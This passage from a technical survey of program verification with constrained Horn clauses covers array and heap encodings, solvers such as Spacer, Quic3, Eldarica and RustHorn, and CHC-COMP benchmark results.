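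Reading from the array is more complicated than writing to it. Translating x = a[i] while tracking cell k requires the values of both cells, so the clause has two copies of the predicate among its premises, one for k and one for i. This makes the clauses nonlinear even if the program has no procedure calls, so methods that require linear clauses, such as LoAT's acceleration, cannot be used.

The translation is sound, so a proof of the new clauses also proves the original program. The reverse can fail because a single cell carries no information about how cells relate to each other. Suppose a program fills an array with an unknown number x. While x is in scope, "cell k holds x" implies that all the cells are equal. If the front end drops x after its last use, the clauses record only that each cell may hold any number, so they no longer imply that the cells are equal.

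Tracking two cells recovers relationships of this kind. An array is sorted if a[k₁] ≤ a[k₂] whenever k₁ < k₂, which a predicate over two cells can express. Monniaux and Gonnord used this encoding to have Spacer prove that a 17-line selection sort returns a sorted array, which took eight minutes. When they supplied the outer loop's invariant as a hint, the proof took one second, but it no longer counts as automatic.

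The choice of solver also mattered a great deal. Z3's PDR engine took 4 seconds on a procedure that reverses an array, while Spacer took 5 minutes. On a loop that writes alternating zeros and ones, Spacer succeeded instantly but the PDR engine failed, perhaps because it can't find interpolants about divisibility.

### Learning quantified lemmas

The alternative is to keep the array and teach the solver to find quantifiers. Gurfinkel, Shoham and Vizel (2021), in *Quantifiers on Demand*, extend property-directed reachability, the method behind Spacer, in an algorithm called Quic3. Like Spacer, it works backwards from bad states and learns lemmas that exclude them. On the loop that clears an array, a run can go like this:

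1. In a bad state, the loop has ended and a[k] ≠ 0 for some k between 0 and n − 1. The loop itself has no variable k. Spacer would exclude individual cells one after another, whereas Quic3 can keep k as a variable, so its target is "some cell in this range is not zero".
2. Excluding a target with "some" gives a lemma with "every". The lemma may still be too specific to survive another iteration.
3. Quic3 therefore also generalises lemmas about single cells. From "if 0 < i, then a[0] = 0" it can form the candidate "if 0 ≤ j < i, then a[j] = 0" for every j. It adds the candidate only after checking that it holds in the current frame.

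The last candidate is the invariant needed to verify the program. Quic3 also generalises by looking for a linear pattern in the values. If a[0] = 42 and a[1] = 44, the line through (0, 42) and (1, 44) gives the candidate a[j] = 2j + 42.

Quantified lemmas could still make individual checks run forever. To prevent this, Quic3 keeps a finite list of instances of each lemma, such as the instance for j = k, and gives the SMT solver only those. Every check then ends, although Quic3 may fail to recognize that a lemma is inductive. If the program is unsafe, Quic3 eventually finds a shortest counterexample.

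Gurfinkel and colleagues tested Quic3 on array programs in C that SeaHorn had translated, with a limit of 300 seconds. On a program that initialises an array with a constant, Quic3 finished in 0.14 seconds after learning 24 lemmas. Spacer had learned 4,483 when its time ran out, and it timed out on all the other safe programs too. In a series of nine array-copying programs, Quic3 solved all but numbers 4, 6 and 7. Gurfinkel and colleagues attribute such timeouts to a limitation of their implementation, which tries to generalise only one term of each lemma and gives up if that fails.

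Quic3 is now part of Z3, but *Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (2021) lists the default configuration of Spacer among the tools in its experiments that can't produce universally quantified invariants. Whether an obligation about array contents is discharged can therefore depend on a solver option.

### The theory of heaps

An array of bytes doesn't represent allocation, so the front end has to model malloc itself, for example with a counter for the next free address. The solver must then infer that all existing pointers lie below the counter in order to rule out a new object overlapping an old one.

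Esen and Rümmer (2021), in *A Theory of Heap for Constrained Horn Clauses (Extended Technical Report)*, propose a theory in which these operations are built in. A heap holds whole objects, which are algebraic data types such as node(data, next), and addresses are a separate type on which programs can't do arithmetic. The main operations are:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| allocate(h, o) | a new heap and a new address that holds o |
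| read(h, p) | the object at p |
| write(h, p, o) | the heap h with o at p |
| valid(h, p) | whether an earlier allocation returned p |

Reads and writes obey nearly the same axioms as arrays:

- valid(h, p) → read(write(h, p, o), p) = o
- p ≠ q → read(write(h, p, o), q) = read(h, q)

The first axiom has an extra condition because writing to an invalid address changes nothing and reading from one returns a default object. Further axioms make the null address always invalid and require allocate to return an address that was not valid before. If an invariant guarantees that p is valid, it follows directly that the next allocation returns a different address.

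The theory also leaves the representation of memory to the solver. Verifiers for Java and C can produce the same kind of clauses, and a solver can handle them natively, translate them into arrays or remove the heap.

The theory of heaps can't express any invariants that arrays can't. Esen and Rümmer show how to represent a heap as a counter c and an array, where the valid addresses are 1 to c and each allocation uses c + 1. A statement about every object still needs a quantifier. They also prove that the theory, like the theory of arrays, lacks quantifier-free interpolation. For example, suppose one formula says that array b results from a single write to a, and another says that a and b differ at two distinct places. The formulas contradict each other because the first implies that a and b differ in at most one cell. To state this without naming the cells, an interpolant needs quantifiers.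 This is a problem for solvers such as Eldarica, which take their predicates from interpolants. In the first test of the theory, Eldarica settled 26 of 111 C programs. It timed out on another 40 and failed on the rest because the interpolants contained quantifiers.

TriCera, a verifier for C, was the first tool to generate clauses over this theory. It turns each use of memory into a heap operation plus an obligation:

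- For x = *p, the obligation is that the object at p has the type that the program expects. An invalid address yields the default object, which has a different type, so the same check also catches invalid pointers.
- For malloc, TriCera allocates an object marked as uninitialised.
- For free(p), it writes the default object to p, with the obligation that p doesn't already hold it. This catches a program that frees the same object twice.

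It rejects code that uses floating-point numbers, strings or function pointers, at least in the version that Esen and Rümmer described in 2022. They tested that version on programs from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, with 15 minutes per program:

| Programs | Total | Eldarica, heap theory | Eldarica, arrays | Spacer, arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions, with heap | 349 | 48 | 85 | 60 |
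| Memory safety, with heap | 128 | 31 | 63 | 39 |

Eldarica settled roughly twice as many problems when the heap was translated into arrays, so its native solver for the theory of heaps was still weaker, even though the theory is the better interface. The difference between programs with and without heap was larger. With its back ends run together, TriCera settled 97 of the 349 assertion problems with heap and 1,109 of the 1,453 without. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because TriCera used mathematical integers and always checked memory safety too, and 25 of its answers on heap programs disagreed with the official ones.

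### Building and traversing a list

The following program, adapted from a C example in Esen, Rümmer and Weber (2025), in *Sound and Complete Invariant-Based Heap Encodings*, builds a list of n + 1 nodes and then walks through it:

```
head = Node(0, None)
cur = head
i = 0
while i < n:
    cur.next = Node(0, None)
    cur.data = 2
    cur = cur.next
    i += 1
cur.data = 3

cur = head
while cur is not None:
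    if cur.next is None: assert cur.data == 3
    else:                assert cur.data == 2
    cur = cur.next
```

In the theory of heaps, the step clause for the first loop is

B(h, cur, i, n) ∧ i < n ∧ allocate(h, node(0, null)) = (h₁, q) ∧ h₂ = write(h₁, cur, node(2, q)) → B(h₂, q, i + 1, n)

The variable head is left out because it doesn't change. With arrays, a front end can use one array for each field and a counter c for the number of nodes, with 0 as the null address:

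B(data, next, c, cur, i, n) ∧ i < n ∧ d = store(store(data, cur, 2), c + 1, 0) ∧ x = store(store(next, cur, c + 1), c + 1, 0) → B(d, x, c + 1, c + 1, i + 1, n)

Both versions describe the same computation and need the same invariant, which differs only in notation. How hard it is to find depends on the property:

| Property of the list | What the invariant has to relate |
|---|---|
| Every dereference is valid | a node's next field and the valid addresses |
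| Every stored value is 2 or 3 | a node's data field and constants |
| A node holds 3 if it is the last, otherwise 2 | two fields of one node |
| No value is larger than the one after it | a node and its successor |
| The list has no cycle | a chain of nodes of any length |
| The values match an input sequence | a chain of any length and positions in it |

In Python or Java, the first property needs hardly any proof. A reference is either null or refers to an object, so the test at the top of the second loop is enough. In C, a pointer can also hold an address that was never valid, and the verifier has to rule this out for every `next` field in the list.

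The first three properties follow from an invariant that looks at one node at a time. During the first loop, cur is valid and its next field is null, and every other node holds 2 and has a valid next field:

0 < cur ≤ c ∧ next[cur] = 0 ∧ ∀p. (0 < p ≤ c ∧ p ≠ cur → data[p] = 2 ∧ 0 < next[p] ≤ c)

Each iteration makes the new node current and gives the old one the value 2 and a valid successor, so the condition holds again. After the program writes 3 to the last node, every node either holds 2 and has a valid successor, or holds 3 and has none. In the second loop, cur is always null or one of these nodes, so both assertions hold.

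The invariant is easy to check by hand, but it needs a quantifier over nodes. Esen and colleagues tried four verifiers on their C version. SeaHorn and TriCera, the two based on Horn clauses, failed to prove it, and so did CPAchecker. Only PredatorHP succeeded. It is a shape analyser, a tool that works with abstract representations of linked structures, and it won SV-COMP's memory-safety category in 2024. When the program chose the stored value with an if-statement, PredatorHP failed too. The encoding proposed by Esen and colleagues, which removes the heap, handles both versions.

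They also ran the four tools on 22 small programs, mostly with lists of unlimited length, and on 132 heap programs from SV-COMP:

| Tool | Small programs proved safe (of 14) | Small programs found unsafe (of 8) | SV-COMP programs proved safe | SV-COMP programs found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaHorn | 3 | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| TriCera | 4 | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| CPAchecker | 4 | 8 | 48 | 37 |
| PredatorHP | 10 | 8 | 71 | 37 |

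Esen and colleagues chose the small programs to be difficult, so the low numbers of proofs on them are unsurprising. The SV-COMP results are better evidence and show the same weakness. A counterexample involves a particular heap of limited size, which arrays describe well, whereas a proof must cover heaps of every size.

### Why reachability needs more

Sortedness is the first property in the table that involves more than one node. The condition data[p] ≤ data[next[p]] reads memory at two addresses, so an encoding needs to track two cells, rather than one, to express it. Two cells are not always enough for a proof, because concluding that the first node holds the smallest value requires the solver to apply the condition along the whole list, however long it is.

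An invariant that describes each node individually may not rule out cycles. For example, suppose two heaps each contain nodes A, B and C. In the first, A points to B and B points to C. In the second, A and B point to each other. In both heaps, A and B hold 2 and have valid successors, while C holds 3 and has no successor. The invariant from the list program holds for both heaps, but a traversal from A ends in the first and runs forever in the second.

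They differ in reachability, meaning which nodes can be reached by following `next` any number of times. Neither the theory of arrays nor the theory of heaps has an operation for this. A quantifier-free formula can follow only a fixed number of pointers. With a quantifier over nodes, a formula can start at any node, but it still follows only a fixed number of pointers from there.

Allocation order sometimes offers a way around the problem. The list program always links a node to one that it allocated later, so in the array encoding next[p] > p for every node except the last. The list can't contain a cycle because its addresses keep increasing. If the program then reverses the list, the pointers lead in both directions halfway through, and all lead to lower addresses by the end. An invariant based on addresses quickly becomes complicated, and inserting nodes in arbitrary places can make it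 useless.

Reachability also matters for run-time errors in languages where programs free memory themselves. This loop deletes a list:

```
while (cur != NULL) {
    struct Node *next = cur->next;
    free(cur);
    cur = next;
}
```

If A and B point to each other, the third iteration reads A after the first has freed it, so the proof that every dereference is valid has to exclude cycles. The earlier program never freed anything, so it was enough that every next field was valid at some point. *Arithmetizing Shape Analysis* (Wolff, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes memory safety for linked structures as a question about the shapes they can take.

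One remedy is to store extra information in each node, such as its distance from the end of the list. If every node's number is one more than its successor's and none is negative, the list has no cycle, and each check involves at most two nodes. But if a person has to add these numbers and update them whenever the list changes, the proof is no longer automatic. Wolff and colleagues automate a more general version of this idea with flow abstraction, which expresses global properties of the heap through equations between neighbouring nodes.

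## Encodings that remove the heap

Tracking one arbitrary cell lets a solver prove facts about a whole array without arrays or quantifiers in the clauses. Some verifiers apply similar ideas to all of a program's memory. Their front ends translate reads and writes so that the clauses contain only simple values such as integers and, in some cases, algebraic data types. This translation either loses some information about the heap or works only for certain programs.

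### One invariant per class

An object invariant is a condition that holds for every object of a class whenever the program reads that object. JayHorn, a verifier for Java, leaves the search for these invariants to the CHC solver (Kahsai, Kersten and colleagues, 2017, *Quantified Heap Invariants for Object-Oriented Programs*). For a class with the fields data and next, the front end introduces an unknown predicate Node(p, data, next), where p refers to the object. Every write must establish the predicate for the new field values, and every read returns arbitrary values that satisfy it.

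In one of their examples, a program puts the numbers from 0 to 9 into one linked list and all other numbers into a second list. It then uses the numbers in the first list as indices into an array of length 10. The bound 0 ≤ data < 10 doesn't hold for all nodes, because the second list may contain −5. JayHorn therefore adds an allocation site to each reference, which is the number of the `new` statement that created the object. If site 1 creates the nodes of the first list, this definition of Node is enough:

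p.site = 1 → 0 ≤ data < 10 ∧ (next = null ∨ next.site = 1)

A traversal of the first list visits only nodes from site 1, so every index is in bounds. The formula has no quantifiers, but it covers lists of any length because p can be any node.

The translation is sound if the program never reads an object before initialising it, which Java guarantees. But it can cause false alarms, because the predicate does not record when each write happened:

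```
p.x = 0                # write 1
if b: p.x = p.x + 1    # write 2
else: p.x = p.x + 2    # write 3
assert p.x > 0
```

The program is safe, but its clauses are not satisfiable:

- **Write 1:** I(p, 0)
- **Write 2:** I(p, x) → I(p, x + 1)
- **Write 3:** I(p, x) → I(p, x + 2)
- **Query:** I(p, x) ∧ x ≤ 0 → false

Write 1 gives I(p, 0), and "false" follows at once. This derivation matches no real run, since the final read always comes after write 2 or write 3. JayHorn can avoid the problem by storing the number w of the latest write in each object. A data-flow analysis determines that the reads in the two branches see only write 1, and that the final read sees only write 2 or 3. The clauses then have the solution

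(w = 1 ∧ x = 0) ∨ (w ≥ 2 ∧ x > 0)

Numbering the writes doesn't help if the same write runs many times:

```
p.x = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    p.x = p.x + 1
    i += 1
assert p.x == n
```

This program is also safe for n ≥ 0, but the write in the loop has the same number in every iteration. The invariant must therefore allow every positive value of x, so the assertion appears to fail.

Kahsai and colleagues tested JayHorn on 188 Java programs, 82 from their own collection, with a 60-second limit. With Spacer as its solver, JayHorn proved 98 of the 119 safe programs and gave false alarms on 14. It never called an unsafe program safe. Eight of the false alarms were on versions of a mine pump controller, which keeps its state in a field that several methods change. The programs were single-threaded, and JayHorn treated their integers as unbounded, so the proofs do not rule out overflow.

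Esen and Rümmer observe that the heap encoder is often one of the most complex parts of a CHC-based verifier, and each tool has tended to build its own. *Finding Universally Quantified Heap Invariants by Horn Clause Transformations* (Esen, Rümmer and Weber, 2025) turns JayHorn's method into rules that rewrite clauses over the theory of heaps. Any front end that produces such clauses can then use object invariants.

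### Numbering the reads

The encoding by Esen and colleagues that handled the list program in the previous section numbers each read as the program executes it. An unknown predicate R(n, c, v) means that, on input n, read number c returns v. In the loop above, the first read returns 0, the second returns 1, and so on, so the solution for R is v = c − 1. The assertion performs read number n + 1, which returns n.

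The clauses must give R the right values without storing the heap. To do this, they fix an arbitrary address a before the program starts and keep the latest value written to a in a variable called last. If S describes the state before a read from p, and T describes the state after it with the result added, the clauses are:

- **Record:** S(n, c, a, last, p) ∧ p = a → R(n, c + 1, last)
- **Read from a:** S(n, c, a, last, p) ∧ p = a → T(n, c + 1, a, last, p, last)
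- **Read elsewhere:** S(n, c, a, last, p) ∧ p ≠ a ∧ R(n, c + 1, v) → T(n, c + 1, a, last, p, v)

Since *a* can be any address, for each read some choice of *a* covers it and records its result. The last clause is nonlinear, so some solvers can't handle it.

Esen and colleagues proved that the clauses are satisfiable exactly when the program is safe, so the encoding is both sound and complete. The proof requires that the input determines the whole run and that the program does no pointer arithmetic. Without the first condition, R would mix values from different runs. A front end can meet that condition by treating random choices as extra inputs.

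For the list program, which builds n + 1 nodes and then checks their values, SeaHorn found a solution in linear arithmetic. For n ≥ 0 it has three parts:

| Read number c | What the read returns |
|---|---|
| 1 to n, while building the list | a node with next = c + 1 |
| n + 1 to 2n, while traversing it | a node with data = 2 and next = c − n + 1 |
| 2n + 1 | a node with data = 3 and next = null |

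Completeness guarantees that suitable predicates exist, but LIA may not be able to express them and a solver may not find them. On the 132 competition programs from the previous section, the basic encoding proved 13 safe, no more than TriCera's ordinary encoding. The best variant proved 50, about as many as CPAchecker but far fewer than PredatorHP. This variant numbers writes as well as reads, stores the most recently accessed object to avoid repeated reads, and records which statements wrote and read each value. It is valid only for programs already known to be memory-safe.

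Removing arguments from the predicates keeps the encoding sound and often simplifies the invariants, but it can bring back false alarms. Esen and colleagues describe JayHorn's object invariants as this kind of approximation.

### Mutable borrows as current and final values

Rust restricts aliasing in the language itself. Data can have several references or a reference that can modify it, but not both at once. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) calls this principle "aliasing XOR mutability". A mutable reference to a variable borrows it, and the program can't use the variable directly until the borrow ends. The compiler's borrow checker rejects programs that break these rules.

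Matsushita, Tsukada and Kobayashi (2020), in *RustHorn*, use this guarantee to replace a mutable reference with two values: the current value of the data and the value it will have when the borrow ends. The second value is called a prophecy because the clauses use it before the program has computed it. Here is a function that increments a number through a mutable reference, followed by a call:

```
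fn inc(m: &mut i32) { *m += 1; }

let mut a = x;
inc(&mut a);
assert!(a == x + 1);
```

With v for the current value and f for the final value, the clauses are:

- **Function:** f = v + 1 → Inc(v, f)
- **Caller:** Inc(x, f) ∧ f ≠ x + 1 → false

When inc releases the reference, the translation sets f equal to the current value, which is now v + 1. After the call, the caller uses f as the value of a. This is correct because nothing else could change a during the borrow. The solution is Inc(v, f) = (f = v + 1), and the clauses contain no addresses.

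The same method works when the program chooses a reference at run time. In an example from Matsushita and colleagues, a function returns whichever of two references points to the larger number:

```
fn take_max<'a>(p: &'a mut i32, q: &'a mut i32) -> &'a mut i32 {
    if *p >= *q { p } else { q }
}

let r = take_max(&mut a, &mut b);
*r += 1;
assert!(a != b);
```

Let f and g be the final values of a and b, and let r and h be the current and final values behind the returned reference:

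- a ≥ b ∧ g = b → Max(a, f, b, g, a, f)
- a < b ∧ f = a → Max(a, f, b, g, b, g)
- Max(a, f, b, g, r, h) ∧ h = r + 1 ∧ f = g → false

If a is 5 and b is 3, the function returns the first reference and releases the second, so g = 3. The increment makes h = 6, and f equals h, so the program ends with 6 and 3. In general, the larger number grows by 1 and the other stays the same, so they can't end up equal.

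A mutable reference to a list becomes a pair of lists, which the front end can split into a pair for the head and a pair for the tail. Suppose a function returns a mutable reference to some element of a list, the caller adds 1 to that element, and the assertion is that the list's sum has grown by 1. The function's summary is that the element and the sum change by the same amount. The solver HoIce verified this program automatically.

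Matsushita and colleagues proved the translation sound and complete for a core of Rust. They also compared RustHorn with SeaHorn on small programs with matching Rust and C versions. RustHorn with Spacer proved four safe programs in which recursive calls could modify variables of earlier calls, each in less than 0.1 seconds, while SeaHorn gave false alarms on all four. Of four safe programs that modify lists, RustHorn with HoIce proved three, and SeaHorn again gave false alarms on all four.

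These programs can create any number of memory cells, so accurate array encodings generally need quantifiers. On programs with a fixed number of cells, many of SeaHorn's false alarms occurred simply because its clauses didn't always require a new variable to have a new address. Adding this requirement removed five false alarms, and SeaHorn then proved four of those five programs safe. RustHorn had no such advantage on the simpler programs from SeaHorn's own tests.

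This encoding does not cover unsafe blocks, because the compiler does not check how their raw pointers alias. Interior mutability is another problem. RefCell, for example, lets a program modify data through a shared reference and checks the borrowing rules only at run time. Matsushita and colleagues suggest keeping the cell's contents in an array, which brings back array reasoning for that data. A program that combines RefCell with reference-counted pointers can also leak a mutable reference, so that the borrow never properly ends. Locks allow several threads to modify the same data in turn, and the core language does not model threads.

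### Refinement types and templates

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as an integer v with v ≥ 0. If a program passes a value with condition P where the type requires condition Q, the type checker must prove P(v) → Q(v). When the conditions are unknown, these implications are constrained Horn clauses.

*Flux* (2022) describes a type checker for Rust that infers refinements in three phases. It first finds the ordinary types and puts an unknown predicate wherever a refinement is missing. It then generates the clauses and finally searches for definitions of the predicates. For example, if the branches of an if-statement produce different non-negative numbers, Flux can infer v ≥ 0 for the result v. The method relies on Rust's borrowing rules because, without them, an unknown alias could modify a variable and make a condition on that variable false.

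For the last phase, Flux uses liquid inference, which builds every predicate from a fixed list of templates. Consider a loop that reads a[i] for each i from 0 to n − 1, and the templates 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 0 and x ≤ y. With the variables n and i there are six candidates:

0 ≤ n, 0 ≤ i, n ≤ 0, i ≤ 0, n ≤ i, i ≤ n

1. The inference starts by assuming all six.
2. When the loop starts, i = 0 and n can be any non-negative number. The candidates n ≤ 0 and n ≤ i fail for n = 5, so the inference removes them.
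3. An iteration changes i from 0 to 1, which removes i ≤ 0.
4. Every iteration preserves the remaining three candidates, so the inference stops with 0 ≤ n ∧ 0 ≤ i ∧ i ≤ n. Together with the loop condition i < n, this proves that the access is in bounds.

The procedure is fast because it never generates new formulas. A template with two placeholders has at most m² instances for m variables, and every round except the last removes at least one of these candidates. Each check is an SMT query with no unknown predicates. Spacer and Eldarica, by contrast, can keep generating new lemmas or predicates forever.

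But the result can only be a conjunction of instances of the templates. For the loop that adds 2 to s in each of n iterations, the same templates give facts such as i ≤ n and i ≤ s, but not s = 2i, so the inference ends without a proof even though the program is safe. It also fails on loops with phases unless a template contains the necessary disjunction. A failure therefore doesn't show whether the candidates were too weak or the program is wrong.

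A larger list of templates helps but requires more checks. *Flex* (Khan, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a Horn solver inside the proof assistant Lean, extracts templates from the clauses and the definitions they use. From the assertion s = 2n, it would extract the template x = 2y, which has s = 2i as an instance.

*Thrust* (Ogawa, Sekiyama and Unno, 2025) brings prophecies into refinement types. The type of a mutable reference can then relate its current value to its final value, so the type of `inc` can require the final value to be one larger. Thrust passes its clauses to a CHC solver, so it does not depend on a fixed list of templates. The evaluation covered RustHorn's benchmarks and new programs, including some that neither RustHorn nor semi-automated verifiers can handle.

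In Flux, the programmer specifies a function by writing refined types for its inputs and output. If a proof also depends on a refined type that someone wrote for a helper function, that type serves as a procedure summary, and the obligation doesn't count as discharged automatically.

### Is code in an ownership language easier to verify?

The case for ownership languages has three premises: the compiler controls aliasing, the remaining obligations are mostly arithmetic, and typical code stays in the language's safe subset.

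The premise about aliasing is true of safe Rust, and RustHorn's take_max example shows why it matters. An array encoding there requires the solver to determine which addresses are equal, while RustHorn's clauses contain only numbers. But ownership doesn't make the contents of a data structure easier to describe. Matsushita and colleagues represent Vec, Rust's growable array, as an array in the clauses and a linked list as an algebraic data type, so solvers still have difficulty with array contents and recursive data types.

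It is less clear that the remaining obligations are mostly arithmetic. Safe Rust excludes invalid pointers and data races, but it does not guarantee that a program never panics (stops because of an error). In *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (2025), Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues therefore used a bounded model checker to check parts of a WebAssembly compiler for panics. Ruling out panics from out-of-bounds indexes, division by zero and, in debug builds, integer overflow usually requires arithmetic. But a program also panics if it calls `unwrap` on a missing value, and whether the value is missing may depend on the contents of a map. One panic that Tafese and colleagues found occurs unless the compiler runs on a machine with 64-bit pointers, a condition that no loop invariant can prove.

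Even an overflow check can require a proof by induction. Khan and colleagues verified a Rust function that computes the UTF-8 length, in bytes, of a sequence of characters. The specification defines this length recursively and guarantees that the total fits in 32 bits. Their solver found the loop invariant, that the running total equals the length of the part already processed. To prove that the next addition can't overflow, it also needed the fact that the length never decreases as more characters are included. A person had to write that lemma and prove it by induction, so the solver did not discharge the obligation automatically.

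The premise about safe code holds for many application files but rarely for all their dependencies. Gäher, Sammler and colleagues (2024) write that the vast majority of Rust programs use unsafe code at critical points, such as inside widely used libraries. A program with no unsafe blocks may still depend on unsafe code whenever it adds an element to a Vec. A verifier can replace the library with a simple model, but the proof then depends on the model being correct.

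Researchers can prove a library's model correct separately, and the many programs that use the library can then rely on that one proof. *RustHornBelt* (Matsushita, Denis and colleagues) provides a logical foundation for verifying Rust programs with unsafe code. *A Hybrid Approach to Semi-automated Rust Verification* (Ayoun, Denis and colleagues, 2025) uses automated proofs for safe code and semi-automated proofs for unsafe code.

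Safe code can also use features that a front end does not support. RustHorn's core language has no closures or traits (Rust's interfaces). Both are common in Rust, and even a `for` loop over a range of numbers uses the Iterator trait. A front end that can't translate this loop produces no clauses for it, even if the invariant is as simple as 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

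## How many benchmark problems solvers settle

Developers of CHC solvers have compared their tools in a competition, CHC-COMP, since 2018. The organisers run every submitted solver on the same problems, each a file of clauses. Ten solvers took part in 2025. *2025 Extended Report* (Ernst, Morales and Bajczi, 2025) gives the limits for each problem as 1,800 seconds and 30 GB of memory, on an eight-core machine. The published running times suggest that the time limit applies to processor time added up over the cores. If so, a solver that keeps four cores busy reaches the limit after seven and a half minutes.

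The problems come from a public repository that research groups contribute to. Kaindlstorfer and colleagues count 2,336 problems in the 2023 edition. In 2025, the organisers ran every problem they could, almost 10,000, so success rates from different years are hard to compare. Ernst and colleagues describe the collection as fairly diverse, but they find it unclear which problems are interesting, and their own preparation scripts failed on two thirds of the files. The problems are not a random sample of ordinary software, so a 90% success rate in the competition doesn't mean that a solver can handle 90% of the loops in a typical program.

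### Results by track

The competition has a separate track for each combination of theories. This table gives the solver that settled the most problems in each track, using the counts that CHC-COMP (2025) published:

| Track | Problems | Best solver | Safe | Unsafe | Settled | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, linear clauses | 1,312 | Golem | 762 | 410 | 89% | MuCyc, 84% |
| Integers, nonlinear clauses | 1,266 | Golem | 734 | 429 | 92% | Eldarica, 80% |
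| Integers and arrays, linear clauses | 139 | Eldarica | 53 | 18 | 51% | PCSat, 37% |
| Integers and arrays, nonlinear clauses | 1,728 | Eldarica | 1,022 | 678 | 98% | PCSat, 91% |
| ADTs | 1,045 | Catalia with CHoCoL | 297 | 146 | 42% | Eldarica, 22% |
| ADTs and arrays | 3,585 | Eldarica | 1,981 | 1,000 | 83% | PCSat, 56% |
| Bit-vectors | 559 | Eldarica | 117 | 151 | 48% | Theta, 31% |
| Real arithmetic, linear clauses | 274 | Golem | 203 | 29 | 85% | Eldarica, 42% |

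Ernst and colleagues list the totals for the two ADT tracks in the opposite order from the table. Their order can't be right, because Eldarica alone settled 2,981 problems with ADTs and arrays, more than the 1,045 they list for that track. The sizes that Weiser and colleagues give for the 2026 collection, 1,131 and 3,607, also fit the table's order.

Only the "safe" column counts discharged obligations. A success rate for safe problems alone would be more useful, but nobody knows how many of the unsettled problems are safe. Jiang partly answers this for integers. Of 260 problems on which Spacer ran for 30 minutes without a result, the competition lists 185 as safe, 35 as unsafe (counting one with a corrected label) and 40 as unknown. At least for Spacer, most failures are safe problems it could not prove.

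The table also has gaps. Nobody submitted Spacer in 2025, and CHC-COMP (2025) told participants that it had left MuCyc out of the nonlinear integer track by mistake. Spacer ran outside the ranking in 2026 and, according to Jiang, left 220 linear and 64 nonlinear integer problems open. If the tracks were the sizes Weiser and colleagues give, Spacer settled about 84% of the linear and 95% of the nonlinear problems. Eldarica came first overall among eight competing solvers that year, according to preliminary results from Bajczi and Britikov (2026).

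No track covers floating-point numbers or has a theory of strings. Real arithmetic is no substitute for floating point, because real numbers don't round.

### Why the two array tracks differ

Eldarica settled 98% of the array problems with nonlinear clauses and 51% of those with linear clauses. Since linear clauses are simpler, the difference must come largely from the programs they encode rather than the form of the clauses.

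Weiser and colleagues' experiments with backward resolution, which proves safety without inventing invariants, make this clearer. They compared it with Eldarica's usual method, predicate abstraction, on the 2026 collection, with 180 seconds per problem:

| Track | Proved safe by predicate abstraction | Proved safe by backward resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Integers and arrays, nonlinear clauses | 1,029 | 955 |
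| ADTs and arrays | 2,256 | 2,030 |
| Integers, linear clauses | 540 | 195 |
| Integers, nonlinear clauses | 633 | 166 |
| Integers and arrays, linear clauses | 53 | 14 |
| ADTs | 76 | 20 |
| Bit-vectors | 130 | 30 |

In the first two rows, the method without generalisation proved at least 90% as many problems as predicate abstraction did. In the other rows, it proved 23% to 36% as many. The tracks in the first two rows contained more than half of the 2025 problems. If we add up the best result in each track, solvers settled 81% of the 2025 problems, or 73% without those two tracks.

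A high score on array problems is therefore weak evidence that solvers can find invariants about array contents, which usually need quantifiers. The two integer tracks are a better test of invariant search, and Golem settled around 90% of the problems in both.

Eldarica settled 48% of the bit-vector problems in 2025, but it had settled 66% of the 396 that Dobos-Kovács and colleagues used to test their portfolio solver. Here too, the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Both figures are well below those for integers, which is consistent with the difficulty solvers have in generalising from machine words.

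### More time or more solvers

Weiser and colleagues gave Eldarica one core and a tenth of the competition's time, and in most tracks it did about as well as in 2025:

| Track | 2025 competition, 1,800 seconds | Weiser and colleagues, 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Integers, nonlinear clauses | 1,019 of 1,266 | 1,011 of 1,287 |
| Integers and arrays, nonlinear clauses | 1,700 of 1,728 | 1,713 of 1,738 |
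| ADTs | 234 of 1,045 | 234 of 1,131 |
| Integers, linear clauses | 1,005 of 1,312 | 833 of 1,406 |
| Real arithmetic, linear clauses | 114 of 274 | 40 of 277 |

The collections differ slightly, and the versions and settings of Eldarica may differ too, so small differences in the results mean little. But a solver that hasn't answered after three minutes will often not answer after thirty, as one would expect if its search has started to produce an endless series of lemmas. In the last two tracks, however, the longer run settled many more problems.

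A different solver can help more than extra time. Spacer failed to settle 260 problems, 202 with linear clauses and 58 with nonlinear clauses. In the 2026 competition, LoAT settled 150 of those linear problems and Golem settled 84, while Eldarica settled 23 of the nonlinear ones. A portfolio of solvers would therefore settle more problems than the best single solver in the table, especially linear integer problems, where LoAT can use closed forms.

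### Disputed answers

Some answers in the competition are wrong, and the organisers can't always tell which. When solvers disagreed about a problem in 2025, CHC-COMP left the conflicting results out of the tables, so a solver could lose credit for a correct answer or avoid a penalty for a wrong one. Martin Blicha, who develops Golem, later worked out the right answers for some of these problems and proposed corrections. In 2026, Bajczi and Britikov reported about 20 problems, roughly 0.2% of the collection, on which as many solvers answered "sat" as "unsat".

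Comparing solvers' answers can expose an error only if at least two solvers answer. In 2026, the competition listed one problem as safe because LoAT returned that answer and no other solver had settled it. Jiang's tool HornCraft, in which a language model proposes steps and a solver checks them, then found a derivation of "false". The derivation passed a separate check, so the problem is unsafe.

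The 21 bugs that Kaindlstorfer and colleagues found give a better idea of what goes wrong inside solvers. Their tool, HornGator, takes a competition problem that the solver has already answered and changes it in a way that can't change the correct answer. For instance, if "false" follows from a set of clauses, deleting a condition from one clause's premises can't change that, because the clause then applies in more cases. If the solver changes its answer to "sat", at least one of the two answers is wrong.

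Eldarica and Spacer had seven bugs each, Golem had five, and Theta and Ultimate TreeAutomizer had one each. Eight bugs could make a solver call an unsafe problem safe, ten could produce false alarms, and three led to invalid solutions for problems that were safe. Developers had fixed 18 of the 21 by the time of publication.

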